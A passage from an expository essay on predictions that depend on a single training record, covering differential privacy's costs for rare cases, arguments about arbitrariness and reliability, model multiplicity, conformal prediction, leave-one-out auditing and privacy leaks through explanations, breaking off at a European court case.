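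The X-ray network did almost as badly, at 0.51, even with so little noise that $\varepsilon$ was about 174,000. A value that large gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, so the mathematical limit can't explain the failure. The training method must have caused it, which left room for improvement.

Suriyakumar and colleagues found no significant accuracy gap between demographic groups, probably because accuracy was so low overall. They then used influence functions to estimate which training records helped predictions most, using the linear model because these estimates are most reliable there. Adding strong privacy changed the most helpful records for predicting deaths from those of patients who had died to those of survivors, who were the majority. It also changed the most helpful group for Black test patients from Black to white patients. The estimates varied much more between individual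 patients than between group averages, so they are weak evidence about any one patient.

### Private models in 2025 and 2026

Later theory supports the explanation based on clipping and noise. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves for a small network that DP-SGD has a larger error on long-tailed examples than on the data as a whole. Clipping shrinks the updates that would store an example's unusual details, and noise disrupts what remains.

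Evidence about whole groups is more mixed. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) surveys studies that found unequal losses even with loose guarantees, but also one from 2023 that concluded the losses need not be unequal if developers tune the training settings for privacy. A group with hundreds of examples may therefore avoid most of the loss. Better tuning can't help a singleton in the same way, because the bound holds for any settings that give the same $\varepsilon$.

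Medical image models have improved greatly since 2020, mainly through pretraining. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 591,884 chest radiographs from five collections. The table shows the classifiers' average AUROC in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Starting point | No privacy | $\varepsilon \le 1$ |
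|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9 | 52.1 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 84.6 | 66.8 |
| Unlabelled everyday images | 85.7 | 73.2 |
| Chest radiographs, pretrained with privacy | 84.4 | 77.2 |
| Chest radiographs, pretrained without privacy | 87.1 | 82.1 |

With the best starting point, strict privacy lowered average performance by only 5 points. But the averages cover five findings that appear in all the collections, so they don't show how the models would handle a disease with only one scan.

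The performance gap between models trained with and without differential privacy is larger for language models. VaultGemma has a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$, and Sinha and colleagues detected no memorized text when they prompted it with about a million training samples. It answered 11 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, while Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, answered 40 percent. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's overall performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

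Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against the real article.

| Subject of article | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, same size | Gemma 2, same data but larger | GPT-2 XL, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
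| Science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Random subjects | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

The figures are the average share of claims that the real article supported. On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, even though the articles were probably in VaultGemma's training data and were written after GPT-2 XL's training ended. When the private models had not learned a fact, they tended to write something false instead.

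In a second experiment, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on made-up facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, for 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At $\varepsilon = 30$, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, the model learned none of the facts, including those that appeared 900 times in total.

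The noise in DP-SGD prevented the model from learning facts that the privacy guarantee would have allowed it to learn. If each of the 60 appearances counts as a separate record, the combined limit at $\varepsilon = 13$ is $e^{780}$, which permits near-certain recall. With more data and larger batches, the same $\varepsilon$ needs less noise relative to the shared signal, so these thresholds may not apply to much larger training runs.

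### What the epsilon values in use guarantee

Researchers typically use values of $\varepsilon$ between about 1 and 10. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov aimed for less than 10, and Ramesh and colleagues used 8 and 16 when they fine-tuned a model on encyclopedia articles. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of 74 studies, finds that accuracy often falls sharply near $\varepsilon = 1$, while models with strong pretraining can remain clinically useful near 10. Accuracy falls most on small or highly varied datasets, such as those of skin images. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that the company has also fine-tuned models with several billion weights using differential privacy.

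An $\varepsilon$ of 10 permits a factor of about 22,000, so it guarantees almost no protection for scan 417 in the worst case. It can still reduce the success of actual attacks, which usually fall well short of the bound. In tests on medical models, *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* found that membership inference became less successful as $\varepsilon$ decreased. The evidence for protection in that range comes from known attacks, and a better attack could still succeed.

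The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. In the same tests, a few patients were easier to detect at $\varepsilon = 1$ than the bound for one record allows, which is possible because many patients had contributed several records. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its training data could include up to seven copies of the same document, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. For a short document that appeared seven times, the limit is therefore $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, instead of $e^{2} \approx 7.4$. The limit is also higher for long documents, because the developers split them into several sequences.

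Published values for privacy loss can also be too low, because training a model several times to choose its settings adds to that loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left this addition out of their calculations, as did Suriyakumar and colleagues.

### Attempts to reduce the cost

**Public pretraining** lowers dependence on the clinic's records if the public data already contains many cases of the disease. If the public data contains only one case, the diagnosis depends on that patient, whose record differential privacy doesn't protect. Sinha and colleagues point out that private fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model memorized earlier, and Ramesh and colleagues found that it left pretrained knowledge largely intact. The radiograph classifiers did best when pretrained on 153,255 images of other hospital patients, which Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues consider hard to treat as public. Protecting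 those patients too lowered the AUROC of the privately trained classifiers by about 5 points.

**More data from rare groups** lowers dependence directly, provided it comes from different people. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that the error due to privacy falls as a group's share of the data rises. If the clinic collects 50 scans of the disease, a model can learn what they have in common while each patient remains protected. Some diseases are too rare for this, and copying scan 417 fifty times would not replace scans from other patients. As Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note, DP-SGD's limits don't hold for examples that developers repeat or give extra weight. The software might then hide the dependence by reporting $\varepsilon = 1$, a limit of $e$, when the limit for that patient was really $e^{50}$.

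Differential privacy could protect only some records, exempting the rare ones so that the model can learn from them. Predictions could then still depend on a single rare record, and the people whose presence in the training data is easiest to detect would lose protection. Suriyakumar and colleagues reject this approach for health care because it could expose minority patients who already have reason to distrust medical institutions. The exemption is easier to defend if patients choose it, because those exposed have then accepted the risk.

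*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) finds that DP-SGD leaves some groups more exposed than others, even though it applies the same rules to everyone, and that stronger privacy narrows the gap. The paper's modified method narrowed the gap further but lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on two image datasets.

**Averaging several models** can raise or lower dependence on a single example, depending on how the developer divides the data. If every model trains on scan 417, a vote makes predictions more consistent but can raise the scan's influence, as in the earlier example of 21 networks. Training every model on the same scans also weakens the privacy guarantee, because 20 models, each with $\varepsilon = 1$, have a combined limit of up to $\varepsilon = 20$. If the developer instead splits the scans among ten models, only one learns the rare disease. The other nine outvote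 it, so scan 417 has no influence on the result and the combined model misses the diagnosis.

**Removing duplicates** brings the limit for one file closer to the limit for one patient. If the clinic has stored scan 417 seven times, deleting six copies lowers that patient's total limit from $e^{7\varepsilon}$ to $e^{\varepsilon}$. In ordinary training without differential privacy, removing duplicates exposes the model's dependence on the patient but doesn't reduce it. In the one-neighbour classifier, each copy had an influence of zero, and the remaining scan has an influence of 1. Deleting scans that merely look alike can increase dependence on a single patient. If two patients' scans support the same diagnosis and the software discards one as a duplicate, the diagnosis then depends on the other patient alone.

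## Whether a prediction that rests on one example deserves trust

Differential privacy limits a model's dependence on scan 417 whether that dependence would help or harm the next patient. Some critics object to the dependence itself, because a decision about one person then depends on who else happened to be in the training data. A doctor may care more about how often such predictions are right.

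### The argument from arbitrariness

Black and Fredrikson describe a person in reasonable financial health who applies for a car loan. The bank's answer depends on whether an unrelated person once applied to the same bank and so entered its training data. We can set out their objection as an argument:

1. A decision that seriously affects a person should rest on reasons relevant to that person's case.
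2. The presence of somebody else's record in the training data is a matter of chance, not a relevant reason.
3. Without that record, the decision would have been different.
4. The decision is therefore unjustified.

They make the same objection to arrests based on face matches. US police need probable cause to make an arrest, but a match that depends on a stranger's photograph in the training data may rest on chance.

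Not everyone accepts that people are always owed relevant reasons. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that private companies are often legally free to make poorly reasoned decisions, but argues that high-stakes decisions need a justification out of respect for the people they affect. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) cite the narrower view that an isolated arbitrary decision is wrong only if it violates some other right. They suggest that patients have such rights, including to informed consent and to consistent, evidence-based treatment.

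It also matters how widely a model is used. An applicant whom one employer rejects for an odd reason can apply elsewhere. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the concern that applicants lose this option if every employer uses the same software. The demand for reasons is therefore strongest in medicine and policing, and wherever one model decides for a whole market.

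The premise about chance rests on a confusion between a reason and how someone came to have it. Suppose a doctor happens to read a case report and the next day recognizes the same disease in a patient. She was lucky to read the report, but her diagnosis rests on the patient's symptoms and a documented case that shares them. Even a single relevant precedent is a reason, and scan 417 can be such a precedent.

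Every learned rule also depends on who was in the sample. As the textbook chapter explains, a car insurer can't predict a driver's accidents without comparing that driver with others. Even a recording of how one person drives is useful only because the insurer has similar recordings of others. A well-supported rule differs from one that rests on a single example because almost any other sample would have led to it. If one patient in 1,000 has the rare disease, a random collection of 1,000 scans has a 37 percent chance of including no cases. The new patient is lucky that the clinic has one, but that luck doesn't make the diagnosis worse.

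A new random seed can also reverse a prediction, so showing that the decision would have been different without the record requires training the model repeatedly. Even if the record did change the decision, the answer without it may be no better supported. Without scan 417, the clinic's model returns "healthy" because the data happened to include nobody with the disease, so that answer depends on chance as much as the diagnosis does. The bank's case may be different, because hundreds of similar customers who repaid their loans could support an approval.

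The argument therefore succeeds if and only if the decisive record provides no relevant reason for the prediction. The textbook chapter calls overfitting a form of arbitrary decision-making, because a rule learned from a coincidence only appears to have predictive value. To make the same complaint about scan 417, a critic would have to show that its resemblance to the new patient's scan is a coincidence.

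### The argument from reliability

The new patient's diagnosis is right if scan 417 has the right label and the new patient truly has the same condition. Suppose the label has a 95 percent chance of being right and, if it is, the new patient has an 80 percent chance of having the same disease. The probability that the diagnosis is right is then

$$0.95 \times 0.80 = 0.76,$$

ignoring the small chance that a wrong label is right for the new patient by accident. A model that had to guess among ten equally likely diseases would be right 10 percent of the time. The single scan is a great improvement on that, but about one such diagnosis in four would still be wrong.

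A second radiologist who raised confidence in the label to 99 percent would increase the result only to 0.79. Better evidence that the two patients have the same condition would increase it to 0.90 if it raised the 80 percent to 95. The 80 percent is the harder figure to estimate, because one example doesn't show which of its features belong to the disease, and the clinic can't measure how often close matches share a diagnosis until it has confirmed more cases. Until then, the figure has to come from medical knowledge or from experience with comparable diseases.

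Whether 76 percent is enough depends on the cost of each error. Let $H$ be the harm of treating somebody who doesn't have the disease and $M$ the harm of failing to treat somebody who does. If $p$ is the probability that the diagnosis is right, treatment has the lower expected cost when

$$(1-p)H < pM, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{H}{H+M}.$$

| Situation | $H$ | $M$ | Probability needed | Better choice at 76% |
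|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drug, dangerous disease | 1 | 4 | 20% | Treat |
| Equally harmful errors | 1 | 1 | 50% | Treat |
| Irreversible surgery, slow disease | 9 | 1 | 90% | Do not operate |

The clinic can often order a confirmatory test instead. In the surgery example, operating has an expected loss of $0.24 \times 9 = 2.16$, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.76. A fully reliable test is worthwhile if the loss it adds, including any from delay, is below 0.76. For the safe drug, the test would have to add less than 0.24, so the clinic might reasonably start treatment at once.

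No single accuracy figure determines when a prediction is good enough to act on. The textbook chapter raises this problem for models that predict child abuse, which typically have an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8. Some of their errors lead to families being wrongly separated, and others leave abuse uninvestigated. The chapter does not propose a minimum accuracy that would justify using these models.

### Three hard cases

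Suppose scan 417 is the clinic's only case of a rare disease, a genetic test has confirmed its diagnosis, and the new patient's scan shows the same unusual pattern. The label on scan 417 is now almost certain, so the chance that the new patient has the disease is close to 80 percent. This is a good reason to test the patient, and to start treatment if the treatment is safe. The model would have missed the disease without scan 417, which is a reason to collect more cases but not to disregard the one the clinic has.

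Suppose repeated training confirms that a model's refusal of a loan applicant depends on the file of one man who defaulted. The file's label is correct, but it doesn't support the refusal unless the two people are alike in some way that affects repayment. If 10 percent of all applicants default and the man's file reveals nothing about this applicant, her risk is still 10 percent, whatever probability the model gives. The refusal is neither reliable nor based on relevant evidence, much like the model's misclassification of a film review because of a superficially similar one.

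She might still default, but the lender would have been right by accident. There may also be a connection nobody has noticed, such as both of them having worked for an employer in financial trouble. If so, the lender should be able to state the connection and check it against other borrowers.

**A diagnosis that rests on a mislabelled scan.** Here the new patient's scan really does resemble scan 417, so the precedent is relevant, but a clerk entered the wrong disease for scan 417. Before anyone discovers the mistake, the clinic may have good grounds for its 95 percent confidence in the label, and the prediction can look the same as one based on a confirmed case. The influence of scan 417 and the data support for the diagnosis can also be the same in both cases.

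A high memorization score doesn't show whether the label is correct, because models memorize wrong labels as well as rare correct ones, so the clinic needs outside evidence. If a laboratory test shows that the label is wrong, the diagnosis has no support, even if every retrained model repeats it.

### Whether a model's confidence gives a warning

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model would give the new patient's diagnosis a probability of about 0.76. But training keeps raising the probability of scan 417's label as long as this reduces the loss, regardless of how likely the label is to be wrong. In the earlier example of a network with one relevant weight, the network gave the label a probability of 0.993 for both scan 417 and the new patient, and it would have given a wrong label the same probability.

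Checking calibration over all patients can miss this. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, each with 99 percent confidence. It is right for 99 percent of the 990 ordinary patients but only half of the ten patients with rare diseases. Its overall accuracy is 98.5 percent, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated.

The clinic could check the model's accuracy on rare diseases separately, but it would have very few test cases. If the model is right about four of five test patients, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 28 to 99 percent. If a disease has only one known case and the model trained on it, the clinic has no other case to test the model on.

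The available evidence also suggests that high confidence is a poor reason to trust such a prediction. Many confident predictions changed in Black and Fredrikson's leave-one-out experiments, which they interpret as a form of miscalibration. Yang and colleagues found confident predictions that could be reversed by removing a small set of training examples. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared a normally fine-tuned language model with one that had memorized too much of its training data. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.145 for the normal model and 0.204 for the over-memorized model, which gave most of its answers with more than 90 percent confidence. This test covered reasoning tasks in general, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for rare cases.

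### Disagreement among equally accurate models

Another possible warning is disagreement between several trained models. Models with similar overall performance can give different predictions for the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. Researchers call the group of similarly good models a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, describes some arbitrariness as an unavoidable result of learning from limited data. Developers add to it with choices made for convenience, such as a popular network design, or for no reason, such as the random seed.

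Lockfisch and colleagues measured this in medicine by training 1,500 networks on blood cell images, breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays and two other kinds of scan. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Accuracy varied by up to 16 percent within a group of 50, but their main statistical test could tell only two networks apart from the best in their group. (A second test, which compared networks image by image, found more differences.)

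The share of images on which at least one of the 50 networks disagreed ranged from 1.2 percent for one design on blood cells to 50 percent for another on breast ultrasounds. The ultrasound dataset was by far the smallest, with 546 training images. Switching to a larger network made predictions more stable when it also improved accuracy, and otherwise made little difference overall. But some predictions that had been stable and correct became unstable after the switch.

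Counting everyone on whom any two models disagree can exaggerate the problem. Meyer and colleagues cite estimates for COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, in which multiplicity affected 44 percent of cases with linear models and 69.4 percent with decision trees. But if 99 of 100 models agree about each defendant and one differs, multiplicity affects every defendant, even though two random models disagree about a given defendant only 2 percent of the time. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the overlap between models' predictions matters more than the number of good models, and that multiplicity may be much less severe than worst-case analysis suggests.

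#### Abstaining when models disagree

Lockfisch and colleagues also tested groups of two, five and ten networks that gave an answer only if all the networks made the same prediction. This usually made the answers more accurate and more consistent, but left some images unanswered. On the chest X-rays, the networks in a group sometimes all made the same wrong prediction, which this method can't detect.

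A diagnosis that depends on scan 417 can be wrong in the same way. Networks that differ only in their random seeds have all trained on the same scan. If the scan's label is wrong and 99 percent of such networks predict that label for the new patient, ten of them will agree on the wrong disease about 90 percent of the time. If only 80 percent do, all ten will agree on it 11 percent of the time, and the group will usually abstain. Seed-based tests therefore detect weak dependence on scan 417 better than strong dependence.

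The clinic can change this by training each network on a different random 70 percent of the scans. Suppose a network diagnoses the rare disease only if it trained on scan 417. The chance that all ten networks trained on it is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3 percent, so the group will abstain for the new patient about 97 percent of the time. Varying the data reveals that the diagnosis depends on one scan, but the group would abstain just as often if that scan's label were right, so patients with a disease that appears only once in the data would almost never get an answer.

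### Listing more than one possible answer

Instead of abstaining, a model can return a short list of possible diagnoses. Conformal prediction is a way to choose the list so that it contains the right answer with a set frequency, such as 90 percent:

1. Set aside some labelled cases that the model doesn't train on.
2. For each of these calibration cases, subtract the probability the model gives the correct label from 1. The result is the case's score.
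3. Find a threshold that about 90 percent of the scores don't exceed, adjusted slightly upward because the number of cases is limited.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The guarantee requires new patients to come from the same population as the calibration cases, but it doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. It is also only an average over all patients. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, show the problem by splitting this average into classes:

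$$\Pr(Y \in C(X)) = \sum_y p(y)\,\Pr(Y \in C(X) \mid Y=y).$$

Here $C(X)$ is the list for input $X$, $Y$ is the right answer, and $p(y)$ is the share of cases in class $y$. If 0.1 percent of patients have the rare disease, the lists could omit the disease for all of those patients, and average coverage would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

A separate threshold for each disease would fix this if there were enough calibration cases. With a 90 percent target, a disease with fewer than nine cases gets an infinite threshold, so the method includes it in every patient's list. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, tested both approaches on photographs of 1,081 plant species, many of them rare.

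| Method, 90% target | Average number of species listed | Species listed for less than half of their own photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| Separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |
| One threshold, adjusted for rarity | 2.57 | 180 |

The last row shows their own method, which divides the model's probability for each species by that species' share of the training data. In the clinic, the model might give a patient a 2 percent probability of a disease that makes up 0.1 percent of the data. The ratio is 20 for the disease and about 0.98 for "healthy", so the disease is the first candidate for the list. The adjustment can't help if the model gives the disease almost no probability.

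Ding and colleagues also gave extra weight to 33 at-risk species. This made the lists include those species more reliably, with slightly longer lists and no noticeable loss for the other species. A clinic could use the same method for diseases that are especially dangerous to miss.

The rarity adjustment aims to improve macro-coverage, the average coverage when every class counts equally, but doesn't guarantee it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues guarantee it by weighting the calibration cases so that each class counts equally. Classes with no calibration cases remain a problem. If 11 of a clinic's 100 diseases have none, they hold 11 percent of the weight, which exceeds the 10 percent of errors allowed, so the method lists every disease for every patient. The clinic can shorten the lists by reducing the weight of those diseases, but the guarantee then protects them less, or not at all if their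 weight is zero. Scan 417 is the only scan of its disease, so the clinic can't use it for both training and calibration.

Conformal prediction, which returns a list of possible diagnoses, is useful when the model splits its probability among several diagnoses. It doesn't detect whether a prediction depends on one training record. If a network gives 99 percent probability to a wrong disease because of a mislabelled training scan, the list will probably contain only that disease.

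### What happens after the model abstains

Meyer and colleagues asked members of the public what should happen when two equally good models disagree. Across a range of tasks, respondents preferred to let a human expert decide. They strongly opposed using the original model's answer anyway, and a random choice was the least popular option. Learning about the disagreement made them more likely to consider the outcomes unfair, but no more likely to consider using a model inappropriate. The survey didn't cover decisions that depend on one person's record, which people might judge differently.

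Human review doesn't necessarily give a better answer. A doctor who has never seen the rare disease may recognize it less often than a model that is right 76 percent of the time. Reviewers may also follow the score they receive. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on whether differences between equally accurate models affect people's decisions.

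Abstaining also has consequences. As Meyer and colleagues point out, a lender that doesn't decide on an application has in effect refused the loan. If a clinic's model abstains and nobody follows up, the new patient goes untreated, just as if the model had returned "healthy". For a patient whose diagnosis depends on one scan, abstaining is an improvement only if it leads to a confirmatory test or to a doctor who knows the disease.

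## Auditing and contesting such a prediction

A doctor who reviews a doubtful diagnosis would want to know which training record, if any, it depends on. No single method answers this well. Influence estimates are fast but often wrong, retraining is more reliable but slow, and neither reveals whether the record itself is correct. An audit therefore uses several methods in sequence:

1. Shortlist perhaps ten training examples using an influence estimate, then add those that most resemble the new case. (A record that the model fits almost perfectly can have an estimate near zero.)
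2. Look for copies and near-duplicates of each candidate, and for other files from the same person. Treat each such group as one candidate.
3. Train many models on the full data and many without the candidate, each with a new seed. Compare how often the two groups make the prediction.
4. Inspect the candidate. Check its label against outside evidence, such as a laboratory result, and ask an expert whether the features it shares with the new case matter.
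5. Decide what to do about the prediction, the record and any other predictions that depend on it.

If inspection is easy, it can come earlier. The clinic should correct an obviously wrong label whether or not any diagnosis depends on it.

Other scores that take little compute can help with the shortlist. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) describes several stand-ins for the memorization score, including how sharply the loss curves around an example and how quickly the model learned it. Both are available from a single training run. But most memorized examples have little influence on other predictions, so these scores are most useful for ranking examples that already resemble the new case.

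### The cost of retraining

Suppose the clinic trains 50 models with the candidate and 50 without it. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that models in each group make the diagnosis, the standard error of the difference between the observed shares is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{50}+\frac{q(1-q)}{50}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{50}+\frac{0.25}{50}} = 0.1.$$

For scan 417, with shares of 80 and 5 percent, the standard error is about 0.06, so an influence of 0.75 is far too large to be chance, while an influence of 0.1 could easily be chance. Halving the maximum standard error to 0.05 would take 200 runs with the scan and 200 without it.

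Testing ten candidates separately takes 550 runs, 50 on the full data and 50 without each candidate. Leaving out all ten at once is usually a better first step and takes 100 runs, including those on the full data. If the diagnosis stays the same, it probably doesn't depend on any of them, although the effects of several removals can cancel out. If the diagnosis changes, the clinic can leave out half of the candidates, then half of whichever group must contain the decisive one, and so on. If only one candidate is decisive, this finds and confirms it in at most about 350 runs. Leaving out the whole group also reveals cases where two candidates can replace each other, which separate tests would miss.

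Ilyas and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks in 17 seconds each, so 350 runs would take about 100 minutes. If each run took a day, 350 runs would take almost a year, and no developer will train a large language model 350 times to explain one answer.

The programming can be inexpensive. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave three language models written instructions for four security tests of clinical prediction models, including a membership inference test. Each language model attempted the audit 18 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded every time for a total of $12, as did GPT-4.1 for $8, while GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of its attempts. The tests didn't cover dependence on a single record, but a leave-one-out comparison involves similar programming.

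Once the clinic has the results, its next step depends on both the retraining and the inspection.

| Retraining | Inspection | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction depends on the record | The label is right and the record is relevant | Keep the prediction as a lead and order a confirmatory test |
| The prediction depends on the record | The label is wrong | Correct the label, retrain, and review other predictions that depended on it |
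| The prediction depends on the record | The record is irrelevant to this case | Withdraw the prediction and decide on other evidence |
| No dependence found, but the models disagree | Doesn't settle the matter | Treat the prediction as unstable and ask an expert |
| No dependence found, and the models agree | Doesn't settle the matter | Use the usual checks, since a record outside the shortlist may still be decisive |

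Reviewing the other predictions takes little extra computation, because the clinic can run its earlier patients' data through the two groups of models it has already trained and see which patients' diagnoses differ between the groups.

#### When retraining is impossible

A clinic that fine-tuned a large pretrained model can repeat only the fine-tuning, which can't show whether a prediction depends on an image in the pretraining data. If the model's developer saved a copy from before the model was first trained on a record, it can rerun training from that copy, with and without the record. For a record used early in training, this takes nearly as much computation as training from scratch. The developer could also train much smaller models on the same data, but they may not memorize the same records.

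If none of this is practical, the auditor should report that the dependence is unknown and present any influence estimate only as a lead. The clinic can still check the labels of the most similar scans and order a test for the patient, which may show whether the diagnosis is right even if nobody learns which scan it came from.

### What different people can find out

A developer with the data and the weights can carry out every step, but it also has an interest in the result. Before seeing any results, it should therefore choose the attribution method, the number of runs and how large an effect must be to count.

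An outside auditor who can only send queries to the model can't measure influence. Two models could give identical answers to every query even if one learned the disease from a single scan and the other from a thousand. Queries can show whether small changes to the input reverse the diagnosis, and may show whether a known record was in the training data. An auditor who has similar data and knows the training procedure can also train reference models, but the results describe those models. It would be better for the auditor to design the leave-one-out comparison and the developer to run it. The auditor would choose which records to leave out, include some random ones as controls, and see all the results.

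The affected person usually knows only the decision and their own data. They can correct errors in that data and ask for reasons or a human review. But a loan applicant can't identify the file that determined their result, because they don't know whose files the lender used to train the model. To challenge that file, they need someone else to do the audit.

Data suppliers can interfere with an audit. Do and colleagues studied markets where sellers might earn more for examples with high memorization scores. A seller could raise the scores of images by altering them, without knowing the scoring formula or working with other sellers. The alterations also raised the proxy scores that take less computation. Their theoretical analysis suggests that an accurate model is vulnerable to this manipulation unless its training limits the effect of any one example, as differential privacy does.

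A high memorization score is therefore not evidence that a record is valuable, or even genuine. If an auditor's shortlist relied on these scores alone, someone could also fill it with decoys. Retraining would show that the decoys didn't affect the diagnosis, but they might have displaced the decisive scan from the ten candidates.

### Challenging the decisive record

Yang and colleagues suggest that people could contest a prediction by disputing the training examples it depends on. They give the example of a teacher who thinks an automated system has graded a student's essay unfairly. If the grade would have been higher without a few of the training essays, the teacher can argue that those essays should not have counted. In general, the argument is:

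1. Without these records, the decision would have been different.
2. The records are wrong, or irrelevant to this person's case.
3. A decision should not depend on wrong or irrelevant records.
4. The decision should therefore not stand.

A successful challenge removes the support for the original decision but doesn't show that the opposite decision is right. If a refused applicant shows that the decisive training file recorded a default that never happened, the lender loses its reason for refusing her. It still has to decide whether she is likely to repay, and a model retrained without that file might approve her for an equally poor reason.

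An applicant could also abuse the argument. Large datasets contain many errors, and several sets of records may each reverse a borderline decision, so an applicant who searches long enough may find a set that includes a doubtful file. The second premise therefore needs support that doesn't depend on who benefits. A fair test is whether the lender would correct or exclude the file if doing so hurt the applicant.

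A loan applicant can prove more easily that a training example is mislabeled than that it is irrelevant to her case. Bank statements can show that a man recorded as a defaulter never defaulted, but whether his case is relevant to hers depends on which similarities affect repayment, and the lender has far more data on that than she does. So once an audit shows that one stranger's file decided her case, the lender should have to show that the file is relevant.

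The proposal is still largely untested. Yang and colleagues did not test whether people could use the sets to challenge decisions. The average set in each of their tests also held more than 100 texts, too many for most people to check. The approach is most practical when a prediction depends on only one or a few records.

### Explanations that expose somebody else

If the lender shows the applicant the decisive file, it also reveals that another customer defaulted. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested how much a system reveals if it explains each prediction by showing the most influential training records. They trained linear classifiers on 2,000 income records, 2,000 records of diabetic hospital patients, and 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. The models were small enough that the researchers could measure each record's influence by retraining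 without it.

A training record often has a strong influence on its own prediction. If an attacker enters someone's record and the explanation shows that same record, the attacker knows for certain that it was in the training data. The table gives the share of training records an attacker could confirm this way.

| Group | Share of dataset | Confirmed if one record is shown | Confirmed if five are shown |
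|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 100% | 16% | 24% |
| Photographs of birds | 0.6% | 64% | 84% |
| Photographs of lion fish | 1% | 9% | 31% |
| All hospital patients | 100% | 33% | 63% |
| Hospital patients under about 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% |
| All people in the income data | 100% | 10% | 21% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander people | 3% | 21% | 40% |
| Black people | 10% | 9% | 16% |
| People under about 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% |

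The groups with the highest exposure were all small, but not every minority was more exposed than average. People under 20 were almost completely safe in the income data, because hardly any of them earned more than $50,000, so the model could predict their label from the general pattern. This fits the earlier finding that a rare record is most exposed when its label can't be predicted from the other data. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times, but the figures for the smallest groups are still rough, since 0.2 percent of 2,000 patients is only about four children in each training set.

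An attacker doesn't need to start with anyone's record, because the explanations display records. Random queries reveal few of them, since a small number of unusual records dominate the explanations. An earlier draft, *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models*, reports that 1,000 random queries, each returning ten records, recovered less than 2 percent of the photographs and about 3 percent of the patients. Better-chosen queries later recovered almost all of some datasets with many features, and large parts of others.

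The lender could instead explain the refusal through the applicant's own features, such as her income. Shokri and colleagues found that some feature-based explanations also reveal whether a person's data was used to train the model, particularly explanations based on how the output changes with small changes to the input. Their attacks failed on explanations that average over many altered inputs, but the researchers suspect this is because those explanations describe the model less faithfully. A feature-based explanation may also leave out the stranger's file.

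*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Nine studied membership inference, and the others mostly tried to copy the model or reconstruct private inputs. The review concludes that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. For example, one study inferred membership from the distance between a person's data and the nearest data that would change the decision. On one credit dataset, this identified 5.13 percent of members at a 1 percent false-positive rate, but in several other tests it did little better than guessing.

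Only one of the 25 studies used influence scores, and its attacker needed access to the model and its training process. Most of the evidence about explanations that display training records therefore comes from Shokri and colleagues' small linear models. Oksuz and colleagues report that *DeepLeak* (2026), which defends other kinds of explanation, reduced membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 percent, with an average loss of at most 3.3 percent in the explanations' usefulness.

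Such defences are unlikely to help much when one record is decisive. Removing the name from scan 417 may not hide the patient if only one person in the region has the disease. A description vague enough to protect the patient may also be too vague for anyone to judge whether the scan is relevant. A more promising solution is to have an independent expert, a regulator or a court check the record and tell the affected person only the result.

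### What European law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union adopted a similar solution for automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

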